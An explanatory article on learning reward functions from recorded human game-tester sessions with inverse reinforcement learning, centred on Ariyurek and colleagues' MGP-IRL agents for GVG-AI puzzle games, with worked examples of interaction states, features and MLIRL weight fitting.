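# Learning reward functions from human play traces so that game agents test like human testers

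## What game testers do, and what can be learned from a record of it

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that takes a record of what someone did and infers a set of rewards under which those actions would have made sense. Researchers have applied it to recorded sessions of human video game testers. They aim to build software agents that look for faults the way a tester does, including on levels that no tester has played. In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) built such agents for three small puzzle games and believed the agents were the first of their kind.

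Game A, the simplest of the three, is played on a walled grid of six squares by seven. The player moves an avatar up, down, left or right, and on two of the four levels can also strike with a sword. Each level has a key and a door. The player picks up the key by touching it and wins the level by walking into the door with it.

### Playing and testing

An agent built only to win needs at most 15 moves in Game A, but some of the human testers in Ariyurek and colleagues' study made more than 100. They spent the extra moves on actions that a player trying to win has no reason to take. In the study's example, a tester heads for the door without the key, strikes the walls along the way, and then strikes the key. If the game works correctly, most of these actions change nothing on the board.

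What it can do is expose a mistake in the rules. Game A runs on GVG-AI (General Video Game Artificial Intelligence), a research framework with more than 120 single-player 2D games. Each game is a short text in the Video Game Description Language, or VGDL, which lists the objects on the board and then what happens when two of them meet. Four lines cover most of the key-and-door game:

| VGDL rule | Effect in the game |
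|---|---|
| `movable wall > stepBack` | A moving object that runs into a wall returns to the square it came from. |
| `nokey goal > stepBack` | An avatar without the key cannot enter the door. |
| `nokey key > transformTo stype=withkey killSecond=True` | The avatar becomes a key-carrying avatar, and the key disappears from the board. |
| `goal withkey > killSprite` | The door disappears when the key-carrying avatar touches it. With no door left, the player wins. |

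Without the first line, the avatar walks through walls. A player who goes straight from the key to the door never bumps into a wall, so they still win and don't notice the bug. Ariyurek and colleagues planted their bugs by removing lines, changing the order or names of the objects in them, and adding false lines. Their listing for the first level of Game A has a line that destroys a wall when the avatar strikes it without holding the key, which looks like one of the planted bugs.

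A failed run can also be useful to a tester. Arıyürek (2022), in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of the same work, notes that a testing agent should check whether failure is possible where the design calls for it. For an agent that plays to win, a failed run is only a poor result. Testers also keep track of what they have covered, in their heads, on paper or in a tool, and try something else next time.

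This work is narrower than "playtesting" in the everyday sense. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) distinguishes it from user research, which also involves watching people play but is meant to assess usability and experience. The tester in Game A is checking whether the wall holds, not whether people enjoy the level.

### Why a recording is not enough

Studios want to automate this work mainly because there is so much of it. *Battlefield V* has 601 features to test, and *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) estimates the manual effort at around half a million hours. Scripted bots already do part of the testing on large games, but the same paper describes them as near the limit of what they can cover. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning agents have since been used in production on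 *Battlefield* releases as well. Square Enix plans to automate 70% of its quality assurance and debugging with generative AI by 2027, according to Nintendo Life (2025).

Elsewhere, automated testing is limited. *Untangling the Spaghetti Code in Game Development* (2026) cites a count by Rzig and colleagues, who found automated tests in only 25 of 97 open-source projects. Those tests covered about 15% of the code on average. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) notes that games are hard to test with ordinary automation because even moving through a level takes some intelligence. *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (2021) adds that randomness makes the correct outcome hard to assert, and that manual re-testing after each new build is expensive.

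One way to reduce repeated human testing is to record a test once and reuse the recording. *An approach to automated videogame beta testing* (Hernández Bécares, Costero Valero and Gómez Martín, 2016) reports that many studios already log beta testers' keystrokes and mouse movements so that programmers can reproduce crashes exactly. It proposes also keeping the logs of successful sessions and replaying them after every code change to check that a player can still finish the level.

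Replaying a recorded session works until somebody edits the level. A trace (the recorded sequence of actions from one session) might run "right, right, up, up" and end at the key. If the key is moved two squares, the same four presses no longer reach it. Ariyurek and colleagues left record-and-replay tools out of their comparison because a recording fails even when only the direction the avatar faces has changed.

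Hernández Bécares and colleagues partly solved this by recording "push button A" instead of the keys the tester pressed to do it. Their system then looks for the button wherever the designer has put it. This requires a hand-built model of the game, in this case a Petri net (a diagram of conditions and the events they allow), and a way to bring about each condition. The replay still works if the button moves, but it follows one tester's list of actions. A tester who struck nine walls on one level was probably checking a sample of the walls, and a list of those nine is little use on a level with different walls.

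Ariyurek and colleagues tried to infer a tester's purpose from a trace. They inferred rewards for kinds of contact between objects, such as "avatar strikes wall" or "avatar walks into door", and gave those rewards to an agent on another level. They collected 427 traces from 15 people, who were told the rules and aim of each game but not how to test it. For each tester and level, the agent used rewards inferred from that person's traces on the game's other three levels.

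### States, actions and rewards

The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Researchers usually model the agent's situation mathematically as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, R, γ).

S is the set of states. In the key-and-door game, a state fully describes the board by giving the positions of the avatar, the key and the door, and whether the avatar holds the key. A is the set of actions, here the four moves, the sword stroke where the level allows it, and doing nothing. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. When an avatar without the key tries to step into the door, it stays where it was with probability 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

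The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The discount γ shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t moves away by γ^t. Ariyurek and colleagues set γ to 0.95. Suppose the only reward in Game A is 1 point for the winning move. At the start of the game, that point counts for 0.95^14, or about 0.49, if the agent wins on the fifteenth move, and about 0.006 if it wins on the hundredth. The agent therefore gets more reward for winning sooner and none for touching a wall.

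A policy is a rule for acting, which gives each available action a probability in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], where s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

An agent with the correct Q-values for the best possible policy could play perfectly by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in every state. In practice, it has to estimate these values. Ariyurek and colleagues used two algorithms for choosing actions.

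Sarsa(λ) plays the level repeatedly, and after each move it shifts Q(s, a) slightly towards R(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state and action. The parameter λ sets how much each correction also changes the values of earlier moves in the same run, which speeds up learning when the reward comes late.

Monte Carlo tree search makes a new plan before every move by simulating many possible continuations. It runs more simulations on branches that have scored well, but still samples less explored ones. When it reaches its time limit (300 milliseconds in this study), it makes the most promising move.

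### From behaviour back to reward

Both algorithms need to be given a reward, and nobody has written down a tester's. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers one from an environment and a record of behaviour. It assumes that the person acted optimally, or nearly so, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. From the trace of someone who simply wins Game A, IRL should recover little more than a reward for leaving by the door. From the trace of the tester who strikes walls and then the key, it should recover rewards for those contacts.

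A more direct way to use the same trace is to imitate it. A programmer can train a model to predict the tester's action from each recorded state. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it produces a policy without inferring what the tester was trying to do.

A copied policy is a problem for testing because it retains the tester's moves for a particular board. Suppose the tester struck a key just to the left of the avatar. The copied policy associates that board with turning left and striking. On the next level the key may be behind a wall on the far side, where the tester would still want to strike it but the recorded moves would no longer work. A reward for striking the key does not specify a route, so the agent can work out a new one for each board. Arıyürek describes the aim as learning from testers "rather than copying or replaying them".

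A copying model could also carry some of the habit over to a new level if it received the direction and distance of the key instead of the whole board. IRL takes more computation, because after inferring the reward the agent still has to solve every new level by learning or search. But the reward it infers describes the tester's aims in a way that does not depend on where the walls are.

A reward function is harder to learn from a tester's play than from a player's. If an agent is rewarded every time it hits a wall, its best policy is to keep hitting the same wall forever. To prevent this, Ariyurek and colleagues track an interaction state, a memory of the contacts already tried, alongside the ordinary game state. Testers also change goals partway through a session, so one fixed reward may explain the whole trace badly. The team's algorithm, MGP-IRL, therefore splits the trace into successive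 goals.

### Deciding whether the game misbehaved

An agent that pursues these rewards produces only a sequence of actions. The framework runs this sequence on the game while a separate program, the test oracle, checks whether the game behaves correctly.

The developer must specify correct behaviour for the oracle, partly through a game scenario graph. The graph's nodes are situations in the game (the avatar has no key, the door is present), and its arrows are the permitted changes between situations. The developer also writes constraints for what the graph cannot express, for example that the avatar must never occupy the same square as a wall.

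At each step of the game, the oracle Arıyürek describes first tests the collision constraints, then matches the board to a node of the graph and confirms that the graph allows the change. Finally, it checks that the proper contact between objects caused the change. If the game registers a win while the avatar has no key and the door is still in place, the oracle reports a fault.

This oracle can only compare the game with the design as the developer wrote it down. It misses any bug that breaks no constraint and follows the graph, and any purely visual glitch, because it does not check the image. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats finding the relevant behaviour and recognising that it is wrong as different capabilities across the whole field. A skilled player can miss a defect, and a program that checks a rule in isolation may skip the steps a person would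 need to reach the same point.

In Game A, finding a fault requires both an agent that triggers it and an oracle that recognises it. If the first VGDL rule is deleted, the constraint about walls catches the fault as soon as the avatar steps into a wall. The oracle misses the fault if the agent goes straight from the key to the door, because the avatar never steps into a wall.

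## Describing a tester's actions as features that can carry reward

When the avatar in the key-and-door game bumps into a wall and steps back, the game state is the same as if the avatar had stood still.

This makes the bump hard to reward. A bump never earns a reward for changing the board, because the board does not change. If the reward is for the action itself, say 1 point for pressing "up" below a wall, the agent earns it again each time it repeats the bump. With the discount of 0.95, bumping one wall forever earns 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20 points, while walking along an endless row of walls and bumping a new one every second move earns only about 10.3.

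The interaction state solves both problems. It changes when the avatar bumps a wall, so a bump and a pause now lead to different states. It also records that the agent has tried the wall, so the agent gets no reward for bumping it again.

The agent has to see the record for this to work. Suppose only the first bump earned a point, but the agent saw just the board. The same move in the same visible state would earn 1 point once and 0 points afterwards, and a policy based on the visible state could not account for the difference. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes this problem for rewards that depend on how often an agent has visited a state. Its solution is to add the visit counts to the state, which makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent can see. Ariyurek and colleagues do the equivalent for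 testing by defining each state in their Markov decision process as a pair of a game state and an interaction state.

### Interactions and where the agent stores them

An interaction is one contact between two objects. Ariyurek and colleagues write it as

ζ = ⟨η₀, η₁, Pos, Dir, Type, AvatarState⟩

Here η₀ and η₁ are the two objects, and Pos is the square where they met, counted from ⟨0, 0⟩ in the top-left corner. Dir is the first object's direction (up, down, left or right). Type is Move when one object moves into the other, or Use for an action such as a sword stroke. AvatarState is the avatar's condition, such as NoKey. The last three fields are optional. An avatar without the key that walks up into a wall in the top row produces ⟨Avatar, Wall, ⟨2, 0⟩, ↑, Move, NoKey⟩.

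Here, "interaction" means the contact between objects, whereas VGDL uses the word for the rules that define what happens when objects meet. The team modified GVG-AI to access all contacts, including those with hidden objects.

The interaction state is a stack of twelve grids, each the size of the board. Four grids record the avatar moving into things, one for each direction, and four more do the same for the Use action. The last four record all other interactions, such as an enemy touching another object or a water bucket moving when the avatar pushes it. Each cell counts how many times that kind of interaction has happened on that square. Game C's board is 10 squares by 11, so its interaction state has 1,320 counts.

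The grids have no separate layers for the avatar's condition, so if the avatar tries the door from below, first without the key and later with it, both attempts go into the same cell.

### From an action to a reward

A feature describes a kind of contact and says what it is worth:

φ = ⟨η₀, η₁, Weight, Method, Type, Rep, AvatarState⟩

The two objects, the type and the avatar state mean the same as before. The other three fields are new:

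| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Weight | The reward for a contact that matches the feature. |
| Method | The direction preference. *Each* counts the four directions separately, and *All* treats them as one. |
| Rep | The repetition limit, which caps how often the same contact can earn the reward. |

A feature doesn't specify a position, so it can apply on a level with a different layout. The repetition limit applies separately at each place, so with a limit of 1, an agent can still earn the reward once at every wall on the board.

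After each move, the program calculates the reward as follows:

1. The game applies its rules and returns the contacts that the move caused.
2. For each contact, the program looks for a feature with the same two objects and the same avatar state.
3. If it finds none, the agent receives a fixed reward, which Arıyürek gives as −1, and the interaction state stays as it was.
4. If it finds one, it looks up the count for that contact and compares it with the repetition limit.
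5. If the limit allows, the agent receives the weight and the program raises the count by one. Under *Each* it raises one cell, and under *All* it raises the cells for all four directions.

The published list of fields for step 2 leaves out Type, but the paper's own example needs that field because it has separate features for walking into a wall and striking one.

Floor squares also count as objects. In the agents that use no human data, an extra feature gives a reward of 0.01 for moving onto a floor square, which slightly encourages exploration.

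This example shows what the direction preference does. A wall stands alone in the middle of the board, and a feature has a weight of 1 and a repetition limit of 1. The avatar bumps the wall twice from below and then once from the left.

| Contact | Reward under *Each* | Counts under *Each* | Reward under *All* | Counts under *All* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bump from below | 1 | ↑ 1, → 0 | 1 | 1 in all four |
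| Second bump from below | 0 | ↑ 1, → 0 | 0 | 1 in all four |
| Bump from the left | 1 | ↑ 1, → 1 | 0 | 1 in all four |
| Total | 2 | | 1 | |

*Each* suits a tester who checks an object from every side, because it gives the agent a reason to walk round the wall, while *All* suits a tester who tries a wall once and moves on.

In the table, the reward stops when the count reaches the repetition limit of 1. In the rule printed in both the paper and Arıyürek's thesis, however, the agent gets the reward when the count is "less than or equal" to the limit, and the count rises afterwards. If counts start at zero, the first two bumps both earn the reward, because 0 ≤ 1 and 1 ≤ 1, and the totals become 3 under *Each* and 2 under *All*. This may only be a slip in the wording. If the code follows the printed rule, the agent has a reason to hit each wall once more than the limit suggests, but it still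 can't collect rewards for ever.

### Puzzles, invisible bugs and 3D games

The interaction state counts contacts but does not record their order, so touching the key and then the door leaves the same counts as touching the door and then the key. In the key-and-door game, the avatar's condition captures some of this order, because a feature for touching the door while holding the key cannot give reward until the agent has picked up the key.

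The counts can also sometimes help when the order of actions matters. Ariyurek and colleagues give the example of a bug that lets the avatar pick up the key only after it has struck the door. The board may look the same before and after the strike, and the interaction state registers the strike only if the agent has a feature for it. The count for that feature then changes, and the agent can learn that reaching for the key is worth more afterwards.

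The shared count at the door can cause a problem when a tester tries the door without the key and then returns with it. With a strict limit of 1, an agent that copies the failed attempt uses up the reward for the successful one. Treating the two attempts as separate goals avoids this, because the program clears the interaction state after each goal.

Game C is harder because the avatar has to push two halves of a key together before it can pick the key up. A feature can reward the contact between the halves, but the agent must work out the pushes itself. Testers solved this puzzle in various ways, which the method did not capture well.

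A bug can also stop the board from changing when it should. If someone deletes the rule for picking up the key, the avatar steps onto the key and nothing else happens. An agent rewarded for *holding* the key would never receive the reward, however often it tried, whereas one rewarded for *touching* the key receives it for the attempt and can go on to test something else. A test oracle is still needed to recognise the fault.

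A 3D game has no squares to count, so it is harder to tell when an agent has tried the same thing twice. Ariyurek and colleagues suggest copying the environment and marking the tested positions on the copy, or listing only the important objects. They left 3D games to future work, but other test agents use versions of both ideas.

*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) uses positions as the features that carry reward. The map is 500 metres by 500 metres, and the program stores a new point only when an agent is more than 5 metres from every point already stored. Otherwise it adds one to the count N of the nearest point. The reward for reaching a point is 0.5 × (1 − N/500), which acts as a gradual repetition limit because it shrinks with every visit and reaches zero at the 500th. A threshold shorter than 5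 metres would give the program more points to track, while a longer one would make rewards rarer and the task harder to learn.

These agents do not see the counts, so their rewards shift in the way Creus Castanyer and colleagues warn about. That matters less here because Gordillo and colleagues wanted the data the agents produce during training, not a good final policy.

A memory this coarse can miss small faults. In *CCPT* (2022), another study of curiosity-driven testing in 3D, an agent reached the goal area through a gap in a wall's collision box. The gap covered only a tiny part of the wall. If one bump marked the whole wall as tested, an agent that hit a solid part would have no further reason to look for the gap.

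*Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) describes game states by named objects. In its maze game, a state might be "door 1 is open and button 2 is pressed", and the agent gets more reward when an observation differs from those in its memory. This keeps the description short and makes it easy to see which doors and buttons the agent has covered. However, the description would leave out anything without a name, such as a hole in a wall.

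Newer agents built on language models also keep a record of their actions. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, a test agent for online role-playing games from NetEase. TITAN combines a simplified description of the game state with a memory of past actions. NetEase uses it in eight game-testing pipelines.

### The cost of remembering

Adding a memory multiplies the number of states. The example board in Ariyurek and colleagues' paper has 27 walls. A memory that recorded only whether the agent had bumped each wall could have 2²⁷ settings, or about 134 million, for every arrangement of the other objects. The agent can't reach every wall and will never encounter most of these settings, but *Each*, sword strokes and higher repetition limits all add more.

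This is a problem for the team's Sarsa(λ) agent, which stores its Q-values in a table with a separate entry for every combination of board, memory and action. When the agent learns how to reach the key after bumping three walls, it learns nothing about the same board with a fourth wall marked, even though the route is the same. The team used only *All* on Game C to save memory. Their Sarsa agent took between a few minutes and six hours to run, depending on the goals.

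Arıyürek and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that the interaction state for Game C takes up less than 2 kilobytes. However, that is the size of a single record, and the table needs entries for every version of the record the agent encounters. Their more convincing answer is to replace the table with a function approximator, such as a neural network, which can estimate the value of a new state from similar ones. Arıyürek names two standard algorithms that do this, DQN and PPO, but leaves using PPO with these test goals to future work.

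Creus Castanyer and colleagues provide some evidence that it could work. They trained neural-network agents with and without access to the visit counts, using the same rewards. The agents with access generally explored more of the mazes and of a large 3D map, even though the counts added more states. Those counts recorded visits to places, so the result does not show how well a network would handle twelve grids of contacts.

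There are simpler ways to limit the growth. Ferdous and colleagues kept a table but merged similar states into one entry. Their agents still covered at most about 55% of the largest levels, although the size of the maps may have limited coverage as much as the table did. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't use a table, so the extra states become a problem only when it keeps its search tree from one move to the next. Arıyürek later reused the tree in this way and had to prune it.

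### Who chooses the features

The researchers decided which fields a feature has, and the object names come from the game's VGDL file. For a human-like agent, the program creates features only for contacts that occur in the tester's trace, then replays the trace to find the repetition limits. It tries both direction preferences and keeps the one that explains the trace better. It then learns the weights from the trace through inverse reinforcement learning.

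Ariyurek and colleagues set these values by hand for the agents without human data. Every feature taken from the design has a weight of 1 and uses *All*. The repetition limit is 3 if the second object can move, 1 if there are many instances of it, as with walls, and 2 otherwise.

Using only the contacts in the trace keeps the feature list short, so the program can learn from fewer traces. It also means the agent has no specific reward for anything the tester didn't try. For example, if a tester never struck the door, the agent has no feature for striking doors.

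More traces would fix that, but they cannot supply a distinction that the features don't express. For example, some levels contain a fake wall that lets things through. Ariyurek and colleagues describe how a tester who finds one will try to carry other objects through it. The feature records only "wall", so the agent learns to try this at any wall, and no choice of weight can single out the fake one.

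A developer could give the fake wall its own name. The VGDL file for the first level of Game C already does this, listing `normalwall` and `fakewall` as separate objects with the same picture. A feature for `fakewall` would send the agent straight to the fake wall, but it would also give it information that a human tester could get only by trying the walls. The features also don't capture timing. If a tester waits three turns before entering a door to see whether the delay matters, the features can reward entering the door but not the wait.

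## Recovering feature weights from a play trace

A list of features records which kinds of contact a tester made, but not how much each kind mattered. If a trace contains sword strokes against walls and a pickup of the key, the program has two features but still needs a weight for each.

Like most work in inverse reinforcement learning, MGP-IRL treats the reward as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + w_K f_K(s, a)

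Here w_k is the weight of feature k, and f_k(s, a) is 1 if taking action a in state s causes a contact that the feature rewards, and 0 otherwise. Because the state includes the interaction state, f_k drops to 0 at a wall once the agent has reached the repetition limit there.

With a weighted sum, the total reward for a trace depends only on the weights and on how often and when each feature occurs. Suppose a tester strikes new walls on the first and third moves and touches the key on the fifth. With a discount of 0.95, the wall feature has a discounted count of 1 + 0.95², or about 1.90, and the key feature has 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The trace's total reward is 1.90 times the wall weight plus 0.81 times the key weight. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) calls these discounted totals feature counts. Many methods compare a person's feature counts with those of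 a simulated agent.

### Three ways to choose the weights

If every feature weight is zero, all actions are equally good, so any trace fits. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noticed this when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and later methods differ mainly in how they choose among the weights that fit.

A small example helps to compare them. A tester starts ten runs next to both a wall and a key, and each run ends after one action. The tester strikes the wall in eight runs and takes the key in two.

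Ng and Russell's method starts from a person's complete policy and looks for the reward that maximises the margin by which the person's action beats the next best, added up over all states. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng adapted the idea to recorded behaviour. Their program finds the best policy for the current weights, compares its feature counts with the person's, adjusts the weights and repeats. The number of recordings it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which would be useful in a game with a large interaction state. However, matching the counts is enough to imitate someone but doesn't determine which weights they had.

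A margin doesn't fit the tester's choices in the example. If striking the wall is worth more, taking the key was a mistake both times. If the two are worth the same, both choices are optimal, but the margin is zero. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report the more general objection that real behaviour is noisy and the features always leave out something the person cared about.

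Brian Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method of 2008 allows for noise by giving every possible trace ξ a probability:

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

R(ξ) is the total reward of the trace, and Z is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all possible traces, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the most random distribution that matches the tester's feature counts, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those counts. To improve the weights, the program subtracts the feature counts predicted from the current weights from the observed counts, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes. If the tester hit more walls than predicted, the wall weight goes up.

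Programs compute Z by working backwards through the states instead of listing every trace, since five actions and 15 moves already allow about 30 billion sequences. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi routes in Pittsburgh. According to Rawat and Rust, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues wanted to sort unlabelled recordings by the intention behind them in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011). Their maximum likelihood method, MLIRL, searches directly for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Rawat and Rust explain that maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same weights if the Q-values include a term for randomness. The choice between these two methods therefore matters less than the decision to use either one instead of a margin-based method.

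### How MLIRL fits the weights

MLIRL starts from arbitrary weights and repeats four steps.

1. It computes the Q-values for the current weights. Each one is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the Q-values that follow:

   Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

2. It turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax choice rule, where b runs over all available actions:

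   π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

3. It adds up the log probabilities of the tester's actions to get the log likelihood of the trace:

   L(w) = Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

4. It moves the weights a small step α in the direction that raises L fastest, which is called gradient ascent:

   w ← w + α∇L(w)

The Q-values in step 1 depend on the probabilities in step 2, so the program has to recompute each in turn until both converge.

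The parameter β sets how reliably the tester picks the better action. At β = 0, the tester chooses at random, and as β grows, the tester more consistently takes the action with the highest Q-value. At β = 5, a tester choosing between two actions picks the worse one about 0.7% of the time if their Q-values differ by 1, and 38% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

The direction in step 4 has a simple meaning. For the weight of feature k, the slope is

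∂L/∂w_k = β Σ_t [∂Q(s_t, a_t)/∂w_k − Σ_a π(a | s_t) ∂Q(s_t, a)/∂w_k]

The first term measures how much the value of the tester's chosen action depends on the feature. The second is the same quantity averaged over all the actions the tester could have taken. The weight therefore rises if the tester showed a stronger preference for actions that lead to the feature than the current weights predict.

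*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) gives a more recent version of the likelihood, in which later actions count for less, whereas the plain sum in step 3 counts every action equally. With a discount of 0.95, the ends of the longest traces from Game A would count for almost nothing.

Ariyurek and colleagues ran MLIRL with M = 20, β = 5 and T = 0.01, but their paper doesn't define these symbols. β is the softmax parameter. M is most likely the number of rounds of gradient ascent, and T is probably the step size α, although it could also be a threshold for stopping. (It can't be the transition function, which has the same letter.)

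### Fitting the ten choices

In the example with the wall and the key, each run ends after one action, so the Q-values are just the two weights. The softmax rule gives the ratio of the two probabilities as

π(wall) / π(key) = exp(β(w_wall − w_key))

The tester chose the wall four times as often as the key. The best fit therefore has β(w_wall − w_key) = ln 4, or about 1.39. At β = 5, the wall's weight is about 0.28 higher than the key's.

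Gradient ascent reaches the same answer quickly. For the wall, the slope is β times the difference between the eight strikes observed and the number predicted. With both weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.01, the first rounds go like this:

| Round | Wall weight | Key weight | Predicted share of wall strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.150 | −0.150 | 81.8% |
| 2 | 0.141 | −0.141 | 80.4% |
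| 3 | 0.139 | −0.139 | 80.1% |
| 4 | 0.139 | −0.139 | 80.0% |

The log likelihood rises from −6.93 to −5.00. It can't reach zero, because no weights make both choices certain.

Real traces are harder to interpret because each action also affects what the tester can do next. Suppose the tester makes both contacts in every run and only the order varies, with the wall first eight times out of ten. Each contact is rewarded only once. Striking the wall first is worth w_wall + 0.95w_key, and taking the key first is worth w_key + 0.95w_wall. These totals differ by only 0.05 times the difference between the weights. To produce the same split, the wall's weight now has to exceed the key's by about 5.5, which is 20 times the previous gap.

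This is a problem for testing, where people often work through a list of contacts in some order. A tester who plans to both strike the wall and take the key may choose the order out of habit or by which is nearer. The fit can only account for that order through rewards, so small habits can produce large weights.

### Slips and likelihoods

Ariyurek and colleagues use MLIRL inside MGP-IRL because it computes the likelihood of a trace as it runs and tolerates slight mistakes or noise.

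MGP-IRL needs the likelihood to decide where one goal ends and the next begins. It fits weights to a stretch of the trace, adds the next stretch and refits, then checks how much worse the new weights explain the trace. A method that returned only weights would need a separate score for this check.

The method tolerates mistakes because the softmax rule never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. If a tester means to strike a wall and presses the wrong key, a model that assumes perfect play rules out every reward function under which that press was not optimal. Under the softmax rule with β = 5, choosing an action that is one point worse than its only alternative lowers the log likelihood by about 5. One such slip matters a lot in a short trace, but the other actions in a long one can outweigh it. Whether testers really choose this way is discussed later with the method's other assumptions.

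Both reasons also apply to maximum entropy, which produces likelihoods and allows for noise. Both methods are slow because they solve the decision problem again for the new weights in each round, which Arora and Doshi point out is most of the work. If M is the number of rounds, each fit in MGP-IRL solves the game 20 times. The program fits each stretch twice, once for each direction preference, so the game is solved 40 times per stretch.

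### Where the weights start and how large they are

The final weights in the table, 0.139 and −0.139, are centred on zero only because both started at zero. If both had started at 1, the program would have finished with 1.139 and 0.861. Adding the same constant to both weights leaves the predicted choices unchanged, since the softmax rule depends only on the difference between them.

The ten choices don't determine the size of the difference either. If β doubles to 10, the best-fitting difference halves to about 0.14, and the predictions stay the same.

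*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes a related algorithm that removes some of this freedom by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. For the tester in the example, this gives about 0.64 for the wall and 0.36 for the key at β = 5. But the constraint also limits the difference between the weights to 1, so β has to be large enough to fit the tester's choices. At β = 1, even weights of 1 and 0 predict the wall only 73% of the time, which is short of 80%.

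Under the softmax rule, a larger reward also makes the person look more skilled if β stays the same, as Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) describe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*. Doubling both weights in the example changes the predicted split from 4:1 to 16:1. The model now predicts that the tester will pick the best action 94% of the time, although neither that action nor the difficulty of the task has changed.

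Šošić and colleagues solve this by rescaling the Q-values in each state so that the best action always scores 1 and the worst 0:

Q•(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q(s, ·)) / (max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·))

Q• then replaces Q in the softmax rule. The best action is always e^β times as likely as the worst, whatever the size of the rewards, so β measures only skill.

This scaling loses information when there are few actions to compare. With only a wall and a key, one scores 1 and the other 0, however close their weights are. From the 8-to-2 split, we can then infer that the tester prefers the wall and that β is about 1.39, but not how strong the preference is. With more actions, we can also estimate where those between the highest and lowest fall on the scale.

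In a task that never ends, adding a constant reward y to every state doesn't affect the ordinary softmax model. Šošić and colleagues also count sensitivity to such a constant as a fault of the ordinary softmax, but their own proof shows that the constant adds y/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, and an amount that is the same for all actions cancels out. The constant can matter in Game A because winning ends the level, so an agent with an extra point for every move would have a reason to put off walking into the door.

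The size and level of the weights matter once an agent uses them to play, because it then weighs them against rewards that the researchers chose by hand. Ariyurek and colleagues gave the agent −1 for contacts that match no feature and a bonus of 10 for completing a goal. A difference of 0.28 between two contacts is small next to these values. At β = 1, the difference would have been 1.39, with exactly the same fit to the tester's choices.

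The sign of a weight can also matter, because when MGP-IRL turns a stretch of play into a goal, it sets a target for how many objects of each kind the agent should try only for features whose weight isn't negative. In the example, the key would get a target if the weights started at 1 but not if they started at 0. A full trace contains many other actions, such as walking and waiting. Comparisons with these can help fix the level of the weights, but only if the program gives those actions a known reward during fitting.

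### Many rewards for one behaviour

The same problem exists in any game, even for someone who has recorded every choice and knows β exactly. Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule gives

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

We can infer only the differences between Q-values from the behaviour. A state with five actions has five unknown rewards but only four independent differences, so without further assumptions we are missing one number for each state in the game.

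Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which β is 1 and the reward for each action is log π(a | s), which reproduces any behaviour perfectly. For the tester with ten choices, the rewards are −0.22 for the wall and −1.61 for the key. In a longer game, this reward is just the tester's policy in another form, so it has the same weakness on a new level as any copied policy.

More generally, anyone can add a bonus to the reward without changing the behaviour, as long as the bonus has the form

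R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where h assigns any number to each state, and E[h(s′)] is its average over the states that may come next. For example, let h be 10 when the avatar is on one particular square of the board and 0 elsewhere. Pressing "up" on the square below it now earns an extra 9.5. Leaving the special square costs 10 one move later, which is also worth 9.5 after discounting. The bonus and the cost cancel, so the agent behaves exactly as it did before.

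On another level, they may not cancel, so two rewards that were impossible to tell apart on the first level can lead to completely different behaviour. Suppose the designer replaces the special square with a wall, and the agent keeps the table of rewards it learned on the old board. Pressing "up" still earns 9.5, but the avatar stays where it is and never loses the 10. An agent that presses "up" forever collects 190 points.

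This failure can't happen in MGP-IRL because its features don't include position, so none of them can reward pressing "up" on a certain square. Using a handful of features instead of a separate reward for every state and action rules out most of the alternative reward functions. But this protection comes from the researchers' choice of features, not from the traces. If the features are wrong, the program can still return precise weights for them.

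A play trace can also leave it unclear which feature explains the tester's behavior. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) points out that someone who goes from A to B may like B or dislike A. Likewise, if the only wall within reach is beside the key, a tester who walks over and touches both may have come for either.

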